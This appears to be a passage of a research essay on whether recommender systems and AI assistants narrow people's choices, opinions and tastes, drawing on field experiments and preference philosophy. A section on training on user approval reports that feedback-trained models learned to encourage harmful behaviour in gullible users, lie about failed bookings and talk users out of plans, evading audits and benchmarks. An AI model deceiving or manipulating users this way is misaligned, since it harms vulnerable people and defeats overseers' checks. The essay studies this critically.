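An earlier experiment found nearly the opposite pattern. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) used data from 1,138,238 visitors to the Canadian website of a large North American retailer over two weeks in August 2013. Most visitors saw no recommendations. A tenth saw a panel of products that people who viewed the same item had also viewed, and another tenth saw products that people who bought the item had also bought.

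With either panel, purchases across all customers became more concentrated on a few kinds of product, but individual customers' purchases did not become clearly more or less varied. Lee and Hosanagar found that the panels led people to explore new kinds of product, but that similar people explored the same ones. Niche products sold more than before but lost market share because sales of popular products grew more.

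The individual result is weak evidence about anyone's range. Only about 1.5 percent of the visitors bought anything, and most of those bought one item, so their purchases had no variety to reduce.

Netflix has since run a much larger experiment, with 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. Aridor, Chou and colleagues, who all worked for Netflix at the time, report it in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026). One group kept the recommender in use at the start, while the other got every improvement Netflix released during the experiment.

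Aridor and colleagues measured concentration by squaring each title's share of recommendations or plays and adding up the squares. The sum is 0.1 if ten titles have 10 percent each, and 1 if one title has everything. With the improved recommender, the sum fell by 5.7 percent for recommendations and 1.2 percent for plays. Viewing moved from the most popular 5 percent of titles to moderately popular ones, while the least popular half hardly gained. The average subscriber also watched 1.2 percent more distinct titles and 0.37 percent more hours.

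They explain that recommenders tend to favor hits because a hit has millions of viewers, which gives the system plenty of data about who likes it. For a less popular title, the system's predictions may be too uncertain for it to recommend the title even to someone who would love it. A better algorithm gets more information from the same data and can match moderately popular titles to the right people, but there is still too little data on the most obscure titles.

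In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, a recommender given users' exact interests narrowed those interests faster than one that had to learn them. But as Netflix's recommender improved, people watched more titles. This is only a weak reason to doubt that accuracy and narrowing always go together, because a subscriber who watches eleven crime dramas instead of ten is watching more titles but no new kinds of title.

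*When Personalization Expands Markets* (Sohn, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports a result in the same direction, based on 400,000 users of a serialized-content platform followed for 91 days. Compared with recommendations of popular titles, personalized ones led people to take up more new titles, and consumption became less concentrated.

### Why the results on choice differ

| Experiment | Compared with | Individual variety | All users together |
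|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Hosanagar, retail | No recommendations | No clear change | More concentrated purchases |
| Holtz and colleagues, podcasts | Popular podcasts | Fewer categories per listener | Listeners less alike |
| Sohn and colleagues, serials | Popular titles | More new titles | Less concentrated |
| Aridor and colleagues, Netflix | An older version of the same system | More distinct titles | Less concentrated |
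| Huang and colleagues, articles | Articles from contacts | More clicks on new topics | Not measured |

Much of the disagreement in the last column comes from what each study compared its recommender with. Visitors in the retailer's comparison group saw no recommendation panel and had their own varied purposes. Adding a panel steered many visitors toward the same well-documented products. At Spotify, the comparison group already had a list that steered people of the same age, gender and country toward the same ten podcasts. Replacing it with personal lists was bound to spread people across more podcasts. The same recommender might therefore concentrate purchases compared with no recommendations and disperse them compared with a bestseller list.

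Switching off personalization may do little to reduce narrowing. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a statistical model of Netflix viewing to estimate that if the service recommended titles at random, engagement would fall by 16 percent and the overall diversity of what people watch would barely improve. Netflix did not give anyone random recommendations, but the estimate suggests that recommending more varied titles is not enough if people ignore most of them.

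The column on individual variety mixes several measures. Holtz and colleagues counted categories, and the Netflix researchers counted titles. Categories are a better guide to whether a person's range has narrowed, but a set of 13 is coarse. A listener who switches from political interviews to celebrity gossip might stay within one category.

Few experiments have measured the variety of what each person chooses. Personalization reduced that variety among Spotify's listeners. Holtz and colleagues mention an experiment by Claussen and colleagues in which personalizing a news website also reduced it, even in sections that were not personalized. WeChat's readers clicked on more unfamiliar topics, though that measure could miss a new obsession. So personalization sometimes narrows individual choice, by an amount that looks moderate over a couple of weeks, but these experiments don't establish how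 common this is.

### How a recommendation changes a choice

People may pick what a system recommends because they saw nothing else or because the system has changed their taste. An experiment on MovieLens, a noncommercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them, points to another possible reason. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) took the 750 films that the site would most likely have recommended to each user and randomly divided them into three groups. The site kept recommending films from the first group. It did not recommend films from the second group, but users were asked in surveys what they expected of those films, which at least brought the films to mind. Films in the third group were neither recommended nor included in the surveys.

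Over six months, the roughly one thousand users watched about 3 percent of the films recommended to them, about 1.4 percent of those mentioned only in the surveys, and 1.2 percent of those neither recommended nor mentioned in the surveys. Being reminded that a film exists therefore explains only a small part of a recommendation's effect on viewing.

Much of the rest seems to come from what people believe about the film. When users were very unsure how much they would like a film, a recommendation made them surer and moved their expectations toward the site's prediction. They also looked up recommended films far more often. A person can therefore change what she watches because she has learned something about a film, without her taste in films changing.

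Watching a film also told people something about similar films. This could produce a loop much like the ones in the simulations, but without people growing fonder of what they watch. Someone who has enjoyed three Korean thrillers has a good idea of what a fourth will be like but knows very little about a Finnish comedy, so if she has one free evening, the thriller is the safer choice. Her viewing narrows because of what she knows, and a friend's good description of the comedy might be enough to widen it again.

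### Half an hour of slanted videos

Platforms don't record what their users believe, so experiments on opinion have to ask people questions. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube with real YouTube videos and recommendations, and used it to run four experiments with 8,883 people in the United States. One experiment was about gun control and three were about the minimum wage.

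In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about the policy and came back a week later to watch videos. After each video, they chose the next from four recommendations, for up to five videos. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. Others got two from each side. Participants answered the questions again after the session, which lasted 23 minutes on average.

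The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with balanced recommendations, they raised the share of liberal videos among those liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it among those conservatives chose by 12 points. Liu and colleagues calculate that picking at random would have shifted the share by about 12 points, because the slanted slates contained more videos from one side. People's choices therefore narrowed no more than they would have if people had picked at random from those slates.

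Recommendations hardly changed participants' opinions, which Liu and colleagues measured on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The experiments were large enough to detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, but most comparisons showed no reliable difference. If about one respondent in six moved one step on every five-point question, the average would shift by 0.04. In the third experiment, slanted recommendations made conservatives more conservative by 0.03 and had the same effect on moderates who started with a conservative video, whose opinions shifted by 0.05.

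The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea that recommendations lead people to ever more extreme material. Participants watched a fixed series of videos that either stayed at one level of extremity or became more extreme. The increasingly extreme series had no detectable effect beyond that of the series that stayed at one level. Moderates shifted modestly toward whichever side they had been watching, so the method could detect persuasion.

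These results count against the claim that a recommender can quickly radicalize ordinary viewers on familiar issues. Most Americans have heard the arguments about gun control many times, and another half hour is unlikely to change their minds. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that months or years of exposure might change them, and that even samples this large could miss an effect on a small group of susceptible people.

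### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The experiment on X lasted longer and used the real platform. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active X users in the United States to either the chronological or the algorithmic feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed before. The experiment switched the algorithm on for some of them, and off for some of the people who had been using it.

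Switching on the algorithm shifted some political opinions in a conservative direction. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, which would move a participant from the median to about the 55th percentile. Party allegiance and hostility toward the other party did not change.

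Switching the algorithm off did not reverse this. On the same index, people who lost the algorithm differed from those who kept it by only 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. About three times as many people took part in this half of the experiment as in the other, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the lack of a clear effect. Guess and colleagues had also found no effect on political attitudes when they switched off the Facebook and Instagram algorithms for users during the 2020 US election. Given the X experiment, that result is weak evidence about how those algorithms affected people when they first encountered them.

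Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to which accounts people follow. After the final survey, they collected data on which accounts 2,387 participants followed. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of those switched to the algorithmic feed followed conservative accounts, compared with 8 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, about 10 percent followed conservative accounts, whether they stayed on it or had spent the past seven weeks on the chronological feed.

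People probably keep following the accounts they followed under the algorithm after it is turned off, but the evidence is indirect. The study collected the lists of followed accounts only once, at the end of the seven weeks, so it didn't test whether people who had followed new accounts under the algorithm still followed them after returning to the chronological feed. We can only infer this from other participants, who had used the algorithm before the experiment and did not drop such accounts when they were switched to the chronological feed.

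Following an account also changes a user's chronological feed. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had been moved to the algorithm than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed. This figure is less certain than the others because it comes from only the few hundred participants who ran the browser extension at the end. If it is right, users who switch the algorithm off still see posts from accounts they followed because of it.

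The asymmetry may have another cause. The algorithmic feed is X's default, so people on the chronological feed had actively chosen it and may react differently to the same posts. They were somewhat older and better educated, for example. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and got the same results, but they can't rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger wish for control.

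A change of opinion also differs from narrowing. Becoming more critical of Zelensky doesn't make someone want fewer kinds of things, and following a new account adds to what a person sees. The experiment shows that a feed can influence people in ways that switching it off does not undo, but it did not test whether a feed can narrow their interests in the same lasting way.

### Narrowing that reverses and narrowing that persists

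Narrowing may reverse when the recommendations that caused it stop, as it seems to have done at Spotify, or it may persist. Persistence alone doesn't show that a person's tastes have changed, because several other things can keep a narrow pattern going.

For a year, the slate offered to Maria, the imaginary subscriber to a film service, held almost nothing but thrillers. The service then returns to offering her a mixed slate, but she keeps watching thrillers. She may have lost interest in documentaries, which would be a preference shift. But she may instead be working through thrillers she saved last winter, as X's users went on seeing accounts they had followed earlier. She may also know which thriller directors she likes but be unable to tell a good documentary from a dull one by its title. Or the slate may soon narrow again, because the service will still use her year of clicks on thrillers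 to make its next predictions.

The remedy depends on why Maria's choices are narrow. She could clear her saved list in a minute, the service could delete its record of her clicks, and a good review might supply the missing knowledge. None of these would help if she no longer cares for documentaries. Finding the same narrow choices a month later doesn't identify the cause unless the study also examines saved lists, recommendations and beliefs.

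At first, Maria's evenings may be the same whether a list of saved thrillers keeps documentaries off her screen or she has lost interest in them, and a year of the list might cause her to lose interest. But the cause matters a great deal for judging the system, because her own wishes count against the narrowing only as long as she would still like to see the documentaries.

### The experiment nobody has run

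The experiments at Spotify, the retailer and WeChat lasted two weeks, the one on X seven weeks and the one at Netflix 60 days. People use these services for years, so an effect too small to notice in two weeks might accumulate, or people might get bored and move on to something else. Barlacchi and colleagues observe that short observation windows and the platforms' own policies limit what field experiments can show.

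A few studies have run longer, but with other aims. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports on an experiment that changed rankings for 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. The experiment compared rankings that promote "prosocial" posts with each platform's usual ranking. It can therefore show whether one feed is better than another for people who have long used feeds of this kind, but not how their interests would have developed without such feeds.

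Records of ordinary use cover longer periods but lack a fair comparison. In a study of Spotify listening by Anderson and colleagues, cited by Holtz and colleagues, the music people chose themselves was more varied than the music the algorithm chose. Users whose listening became more varied over time had shifted away from algorithmic recommendations. The recommendations may have been limiting the variety of their listening, or, just as possibly, these users first grew curious about other music and then stopped using recommendations that didn't offer it.

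No published experiment seems to have measured how people's tastes change over years of steadily using a recommender, compared with similar people who used none or a very different one. Such an experiment would ideally start with new users, because the result on X suggests that people who have already spent years with an algorithm may change little when they lose it. Both groups would need to choose from the same options at the end, because otherwise a difference in their choices might only reflect a difference in what they saw.

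Companies have little reason to run a long controlled experiment. Some users would get a service the company considers worse, perhaps for years, and many would leave. The people most bothered by poor recommendations would leave first, so those who stayed would no longer be comparable with the other group. Outside researchers can't easily run one either. Liu and colleagues had trouble finding enough participants for half-hour sessions, and they suspect that if the effects are smaller than their study could detect, controlled experiments may never find them.

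## Do AI assistants narrow options and preferences too?

Maria, the imaginary film subscriber, could also ask an AI assistant what to watch tonight. It might recommend one thriller and explain why in two sentences. A slate would have shown her nine other titles, and she might have noticed that none was a documentary. The assistant's reply gives her no such clue because it doesn't show the other options.

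### One answer instead of a slate

An assistant that recommends only one item can turn a slight preference into an exclusive one. Suppose a system estimates that Maria has a 51 percent chance of enjoying the best thriller and a 49 percent chance of enjoying the best documentary. A slate of recommendations can include both. An assistant that names only its top pick will name a thriller every evening until its estimates change, which could take a long time if it learns only from how she responds to thrillers.

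According to *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), Google's AI Mode searches 50 billion product listings before it writes its suggestions.

An assistant also argues for what it suggests. On MovieLens, recommendations worked largely by changing what people expected of a film, and an assistant can go further by giving reasons that fit what it remembers about the user. Conversation lets Maria ask for something different or ask what else there was, but she first has to suspect that something is missing.

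Researchers have a similar problem. They could save the first hundred posts of a feed on X and count the news articles, but one answer from an assistant doesn't show which other answers it could have given. Many experiments therefore ask one model the same question many times, or ask many models, and compare the answers.

### How alike are the answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 leading language models on 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots. Each model answered each request 50 times. Software converted every answer into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar vectors. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated texts.

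When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen gave identical answers when asked for a motto for a self-help page.

These numbers alone don't make clear whether 0.8 is high. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that answers to unrelated requests score about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same request score higher because they share a topic and usually a format. They therefore also scored pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of them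 scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do repeat themselves, though less than the raw scores suggest.

The original study also had no human answers to compare with. Most of the models called time a river, but people have used that metaphor since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

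*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models 96 short prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. It asked for single words so that it could count exact matches instead of using similarity scores. For 20 of the categories, it could also compare the models with American students who had listed examples for psychologists around 2004. "Oak" made up 95 percent of the models' answers about trees, while 31 percent of the students listed it first. On average across the 20 categories, the most common answer made up 69 percent of the models' answers and 36 percent of the students' first responses.

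At those rates, three models picked at random would all answer "oak" about 86 percent of the time (0.95³), while three students would all do so about 3 percent of the time (0.31³). Someone who consults a second and third assistant for a fresh opinion may gain very little. The comparison isn't exact, since the students were listing as many examples as they could, and one-word answers don't show how models handle a longer conversation. Still, it is better evidence of sameness than the similarity scores because it includes a human baseline.

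Much of the convergence seems to appear when developers turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions. OLMo's developers publish copies of this open model from each stage of its training. In one version, the share of answers that matched the other models' favorite rose from 23 to 54 percent after training on example conversations, and later stages changed little. Part of that rise comes from learning to answer questions at all. Before the conversation training, the model already ranked the favorite above other leading candidates in 68 percent of categories, so the training may mostly have made the model follow an existing preference more consistently.

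Users can ask for less predictable answers, with mixed results. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different fruits instead of 4, but durian made up 44 percent of the answers and the top three fruits made up 84 percent. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share of the answers the researchers could classify fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

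Studies disagree about whether models are growing more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, models from different companies gave increasingly similar lists. The average distance between the lists (1 minus the cosine similarity) fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On ordinary requests, the distance between responses fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The study treated each list as one text, so a shared style of writing lists could explain part of the larger drop. Parikh found no general trend once he separated small models from large ones. Several companies' models had become more conventional, but some of Anthropic's recent Claude models had become less so.

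### The same ideas for everyone

A person who works with an assistant may not notice the narrowing, because it appears when many users ask for ideas and get the same ten. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and language models each produced ten ideas in a row, and both added new categories of idea at nearly the same rate. One user brainstorming with a model may therefore see about as much variety as a human partner would offer.

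*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that fits this pattern. People who used ChatGPT each came up with more ideas than people who used another creativity tool, but their ideas were more alike as a group because the model had suggested similar ideas to different users. With recommenders, too, variety for each individual and variety across the population can move in opposite directions.

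Similar answers from an assistant affect an individual most when the assistant replaces several sources. Someone who used to get three different book recommendations from three friends will have fewer books to choose from if all three now repeat the same title from an assistant.

### What a shopping agent buys

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to study how AI agents choose when they buy for someone. They showed an agent eight products in two rows of four and told it to buy a good one for a typical person. They shuffled the products' positions and randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts and badges to measure the effect of each. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

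A product's position alone made a large difference to how often the agents chose it. If all eight products were identical, an agent without position bias would choose each one 12.5 percent of the time. By the researchers' estimates, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the product in the bottom right corner 4.5 percent of the time, and would choose that same product about five times as often if it were in one of the two middle places in the top row. GPT-4.1 favored the left column instead. Telling the agents to ignore position hardly reduced the bias, and it persisted when they received a plain text list instead of a web page.

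Badges and wording also affected which product an agent chose. The table shows the effects on a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10 percent of the time.

| Agent | With a "Sponsored" tag | With an "Overall Pick" badge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% |

In another test, a second AI rewrote one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. In three quarters of the cases, sales did not clearly change. In the rest, the gains were large, including 23.6 percentage points for one phone cover. A seller who learns an agent's habits could therefore influence what many customers get, and those customers would never see the wording that changed the agent's choice.

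When only the products' positions were shuffled, the agents never bought two of the eight stapler brands. Different agents had different favorites. Claude chose one Fitbit watch 45 percent of the time, while the other two agents chose it about 25 percent of the time. More products would therefore sell if shoppers used a mixture of agents than if everyone used the same one. But an update can suddenly change an agent's preferences. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row.

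These figures don't show that agents' purchases are narrower than people's, because Allouah and colleagues had no human comparison group, and people also favor products with badges and items near the top of a page. The study also gave the agents as little guidance as possible. Many real users would state a budget or a brand, and the newest of the tested models followed such instructions almost perfectly. The bias matters most when users leave the details to the agent, which is a large part of why people use one. An agent can also compare far more products than a person has patience for, but the study couldn't test that advantage because its shop had only eight products.

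### One added sentence

Assistants that remember their users may store facts that have little to do with the current request. Gan and Dong (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, tested how such a fact affects recommendations. They gave three language models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a list of 25 films or songs that a real person had enjoyed. They kept the list the same and varied the last part of the prompt. One version added a sentence stating the person's gender, age group or both. Others only reworded the request, because language models often change their answers when the wording changes.

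They scored how much two lists of 20 items differed, with 0 meaning identical lists and changes near the top counting most. Rewording alone produced average differences of 0.45 to 0.61. The added sentence raised these by 0.03 to 0.08. This increase was small, but for both films and songs, and with all three models, the lists moved toward items more popular in the person's demographic group than among users in general.

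A woman whose 25 example films are mostly westerns may get somewhat fewer westerns, and more of what other women watch, because the prompt mentions that she is a woman. Such information might help when a user has no history. But here the model already had 25 examples of what the person liked, so it is harder to defend letting the group's tastes make the list match the person's less closely. The researchers put the fact into the prompt themselves, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a commercial assistant with memory.

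### Opinions that arrive as suggestions

An assistant that helps people write can also affect what they think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others were split into two groups, who saw gray text continuing their sentences whenever they paused and could accept it word by word. The text came from GPT-3, with hidden instructions to argue in one group that social media is good for society, and in the other that it is bad.

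Participants who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to support the assistant's position in a given sentence as those who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those without an assistant. The critical assistant shifted opinion about as much in the other direction, roughly a fifth of a standard deviation.

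Few participants noticed the assistant's bias. Only 10 percent of those whose view it shared and 30 percent of those whose view it opposed said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. Most people didn't simply accept the suggested text, and on average they wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely by themselves. The assistant influenced posts from the first sentence on, which is evidence against the explanation that it gradually persuaded people with good arguments. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from what they find themselves writing.

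*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports the same result on other subjects. In two further experiments with 2,582 people, participants' attitudes moved toward the assistant's position. The issues included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

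Commercial assistants aren't usually instructed to take one side. *Reactive Writers* (2026) treats the openly opinionated assistant as an extreme case, but points out that any assistant has to choose which examples, framings and arguments to offer. AI can also influence users who aren't writing. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results, and those who saw an AI summary reported views closer to its stance than people who saw no summary did. Summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than those in the middle.

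As with X's feed, changing one person's opinion isn't narrowing, but an assistant that pulls millions of people with scattered views a little toward the same position can narrow opinion by bringing those views closer together. The writing experiments measured attitudes shortly after the task, so they don't show whether the shift lasts a week or grows with daily use. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* offers a hint about repeated use from a much simpler task. Over 300 trials, people judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased algorithm's answer. They changed their own answer in about a third of the trials where the algorithm disagreed, and the interaction increased their own bias.

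### Training on approval

Nobody in the writing experiments trained the assistant to change minds. But companies can train assistants on their users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up, which creates an incentive like the one behind user tampering in recommenders. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns from such training. They used other language models to simulate users and mostly trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model.

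In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Nearly all of them rewarded sensible advice, but 2 percent, whose profiles suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. After several rounds of training, the model encouraged these users and still gave the others appropriate advice.

Such targeting is hard to detect with averages. An auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 percent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none with a susceptible user. The trained models also scored about as well as before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

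Another setting, in which the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that failed, comes closer to narrowing. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to make them doubt that they wanted the trip, for instance because of the weather. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the model stopped lying but more often talked users out of booking. A user who is talked out of the trip loses an option and believes it was their own decision.

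This is evidence about incentives, since the researchers used simulated users and designed them to be exploitable. It also doesn't show that assistants learn to reshape tastes over the long run, because training covered only one or two exchanges at a time. Williams and colleagues also tried up to ten, which should reward a model more for changing a user early on, but the training was too unstable to increase the harmful behavior much.

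### What assistants can open up

The best evidence that assistants widen options also comes from brainstorming. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared students' ideas for new products under $50 with ideas from GPT-4. The model's ideas were seven times more likely to rank in the top tenth for customers' willingness to buy, but they were also more alike. Ideas from a model cost almost nothing, though, and as the researchers went from 100 ideas to 1,000, their range widened until it nearly matched the human range. Combining models from different companies and giving the model varied personas also increased variety. The models still had difficulty producing some kinds of ideas that people had thought of.

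So a manager who can sort through a thousand ideas from a model may end up with more good options than a group of people would have produced, but someone who asks for one gift idea gets the one the model is most likely to generate.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of published papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction and found less uniformity than the laboratory results might suggest. Vocabulary had become more varied, by 18.9 percent on one measure, and sentence rhythm had not become more uniform. Shared phrases became more common from 2021 on, but the rise began before authors could have used AI assistants. The vocabulary measure covers only the words within each paper, so papers could each use richer language and still make similar arguments.

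Most of these experiments gave people or models tasks that people can manage alone, such as naming a tree, choosing a mousepad or saying what they think of social media. Assistants may widen options most on tasks that someone could hardly begin without help. A tenant who has never heard of a "break clause" can't search for one, but she can paste her lease into an assistant and ask whether she can leave early. A correct answer gives her an option she effectively lacked, and it is just as useful to her if every other tenant who asks gets the same reply. If the assistant mentions only the break clause when she could also sublet, she is better off than with no help but worse off than with an adviser who mentioned both.

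## Would a better-informed, more reflective user reject the narrowing?

The tenant whose assistant mentions only the break clause would want to hear about subletting if she knew it was possible. Under the idealized-preference standard, that is enough to count the omission against the assistant. Maria, the imaginary film subscriber, is a harder case if a year of thrillers has left her with no interest in documentaries, because she now gets what she wants. The standard detects the narrowing if a well-informed Maria would still object to it. But she might approve only because the service changed her tastes, and the standard would then approve the service's influence based on preferences that the influence itself produced.

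### What the standard corrects

People often want things that turn out badly for them and ignore things they would enjoy. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who is desperate to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know they are a poor match, and someone who would love pineapple but has no wish to taste it. A few philosophers still prefer to count actual wants. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, argues that false or missing beliefs are no good reason to replace a person's actual wants with hypothetical ones. On that view, the thrillers Maria wants are good for her however she came to want them.

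The more influential theories correct people's wants first, and they differ in how much. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) distinguishes informed preferences from ideal ones. Informed preferences are those a person can form from accurate information and careful judgment about the choice at hand, a view for which Fumagalli cites the philosopher James Griffin. Ideal preferences are those the person would have with complete information and unlimited mental powers. The economist John Harsanyi's "true preferences" are ideal in this sense, because they are what someone would prefer if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the best state of mind for a rational choice.

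The philosopher Richard Brandt described a process that people could actually go through to correct their desires, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. They repeatedly bring the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments, without anyone telling them what to value. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it survives this process.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives the clearest procedure:

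1. Take the actual person, with her tastes, abilities, circumstances and history.
2. Give her complete and vivid knowledge of all these and of the world around her.
3. Remove every flaw in the way she reasons from ends to means.
4. Ask what she would want her actual self to want, if she were to find herself back in that self's position.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. "Lonnie-Plus", the version of him who has been through the first three steps, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids instead. Railton concludes that clear liquids are good for Lonnie. They are good for him because of facts such as the state of his body, his existing tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, and Lonnie-Plus's wish only reflects those facts.

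The last step is there because an advisor's needs differ from those of the person they advise. An advisor who knows everything has no use for a film review, but may want Maria to read one.

In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a related idea, coherent extrapolated volition, as a goal for very advanced AI. It covers humanity as a whole but begins with individuals. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, he describes an AI that models how someone makes decisions, separates the person's values from their beliefs, replaces the beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. If someone is about to drink a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, the original model predicts that they will drink it, while the corrected one shows that they would want water instead. The AI could also run the model for longer, to imitate further reflection, and give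 it more self-knowledge.

### What a well-informed user would notice

The standard works best for options that a user never sees. Sobel argues that informed desires deserve more weight than uninformed ones because they respond to what an option would be like. He compares forming such desires to a careful taste test of ice cream, in which people cleanse their palates between flavors, arrive equally hungry and try the flavors in varying order. A feed gives its users no such test. In the invented feed with five categories, C, D and E have no slots by the end of the year, so the user's low interest in them no longer rests on recent experience.

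Narrowing that a better-informed user would reject may be common, since recommendations on MovieLens worked largely by changing what people believed about a film. If a viewer who sticks to Korean thrillers would love a Finnish comedy, a better-informed version of her would know this and want her to try it. Her present indifference doesn't count against the comedy, because she hasn't seen it.

The standard also detects influence that depends on deception. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that learned to talk simulated users out of a trip when its booking tool failed. A real user who knew about the failure and what the weather would actually be like might well still want to go.

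Railton's advisor also knows the person's history, which for Maria includes how the service filled her slate. She scrolled past documentaries because she was saving them for a quieter evening, and the software treated this as a lack of interest. Railton points out that people sometimes suspect that a few striking features of a thing have captivated them, or that a few features of the alternatives have put them off. Knowing how a taste arose can confirm such a suspicion, and that may be enough for Maria to disown the taste.

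Brandt's therapy could go further, because it works on the associations behind a desire. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* describes the therapy as trying to change associations that people acquired through childhood conditioning, partly by training them to notice differences. A child who sat through dull films at school may later avoid documentaries in general. A feed could do something similar to an adult, for instance by showing her so many angry political videos that she starts to find the whole subject exhausting. She might recover some interest if she vividly recalled that politics also includes the plan for a new bus route near her house.

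An advisor doesn't have to endorse the person's present wants, either. Lonnie wants milk, but his advisor wants him to want something else. Lonnie's ability to acquire new tastes helps determine his interests, so Maria's ability to regain an old one should help determine hers. If watching three documentaries would make her enjoy them again, and she would then like her evenings better, her advisor has a reason to want her to watch those three. This is probably the best argument that the standard can detect a change in taste as well as a gap in knowledge.

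### Why she might approve anyway

That argument depends on what Maria is like after her year of thrillers. Sobel describes a full-information account as starting from the actual agent "as she is" and improving her information. Railton specifies in a footnote that something is good for a person at a given time if it serves an interest based on facts that hold at that time, and he sets aside how interests evolve. A service that changes Maria's tastes therefore changes the facts that determine what is good for her. In January, documentaries were good for her partly because she enjoyed them. By December she may enjoy only thrillers and have little capacity to enjoy anything else. Brown contends that recommenders influence who people are as well as what they do. If he is right, the system being judged has already partly shaped the person Railton's procedure starts from.

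Learning where a taste came from doesn't necessarily weaken it. Most people know why they like the food they grew up with, and still like it. Learning facts also doesn't reliably bring back a lost taste. An adult can remember exactly how exciting a cartoon was at age seven and still find it dull. Lonnie is an easy case because he wants to settle his stomach, and milk won't do that. Maria watches thrillers because she enjoys them, so she may not be making a mistake that more information could correct.

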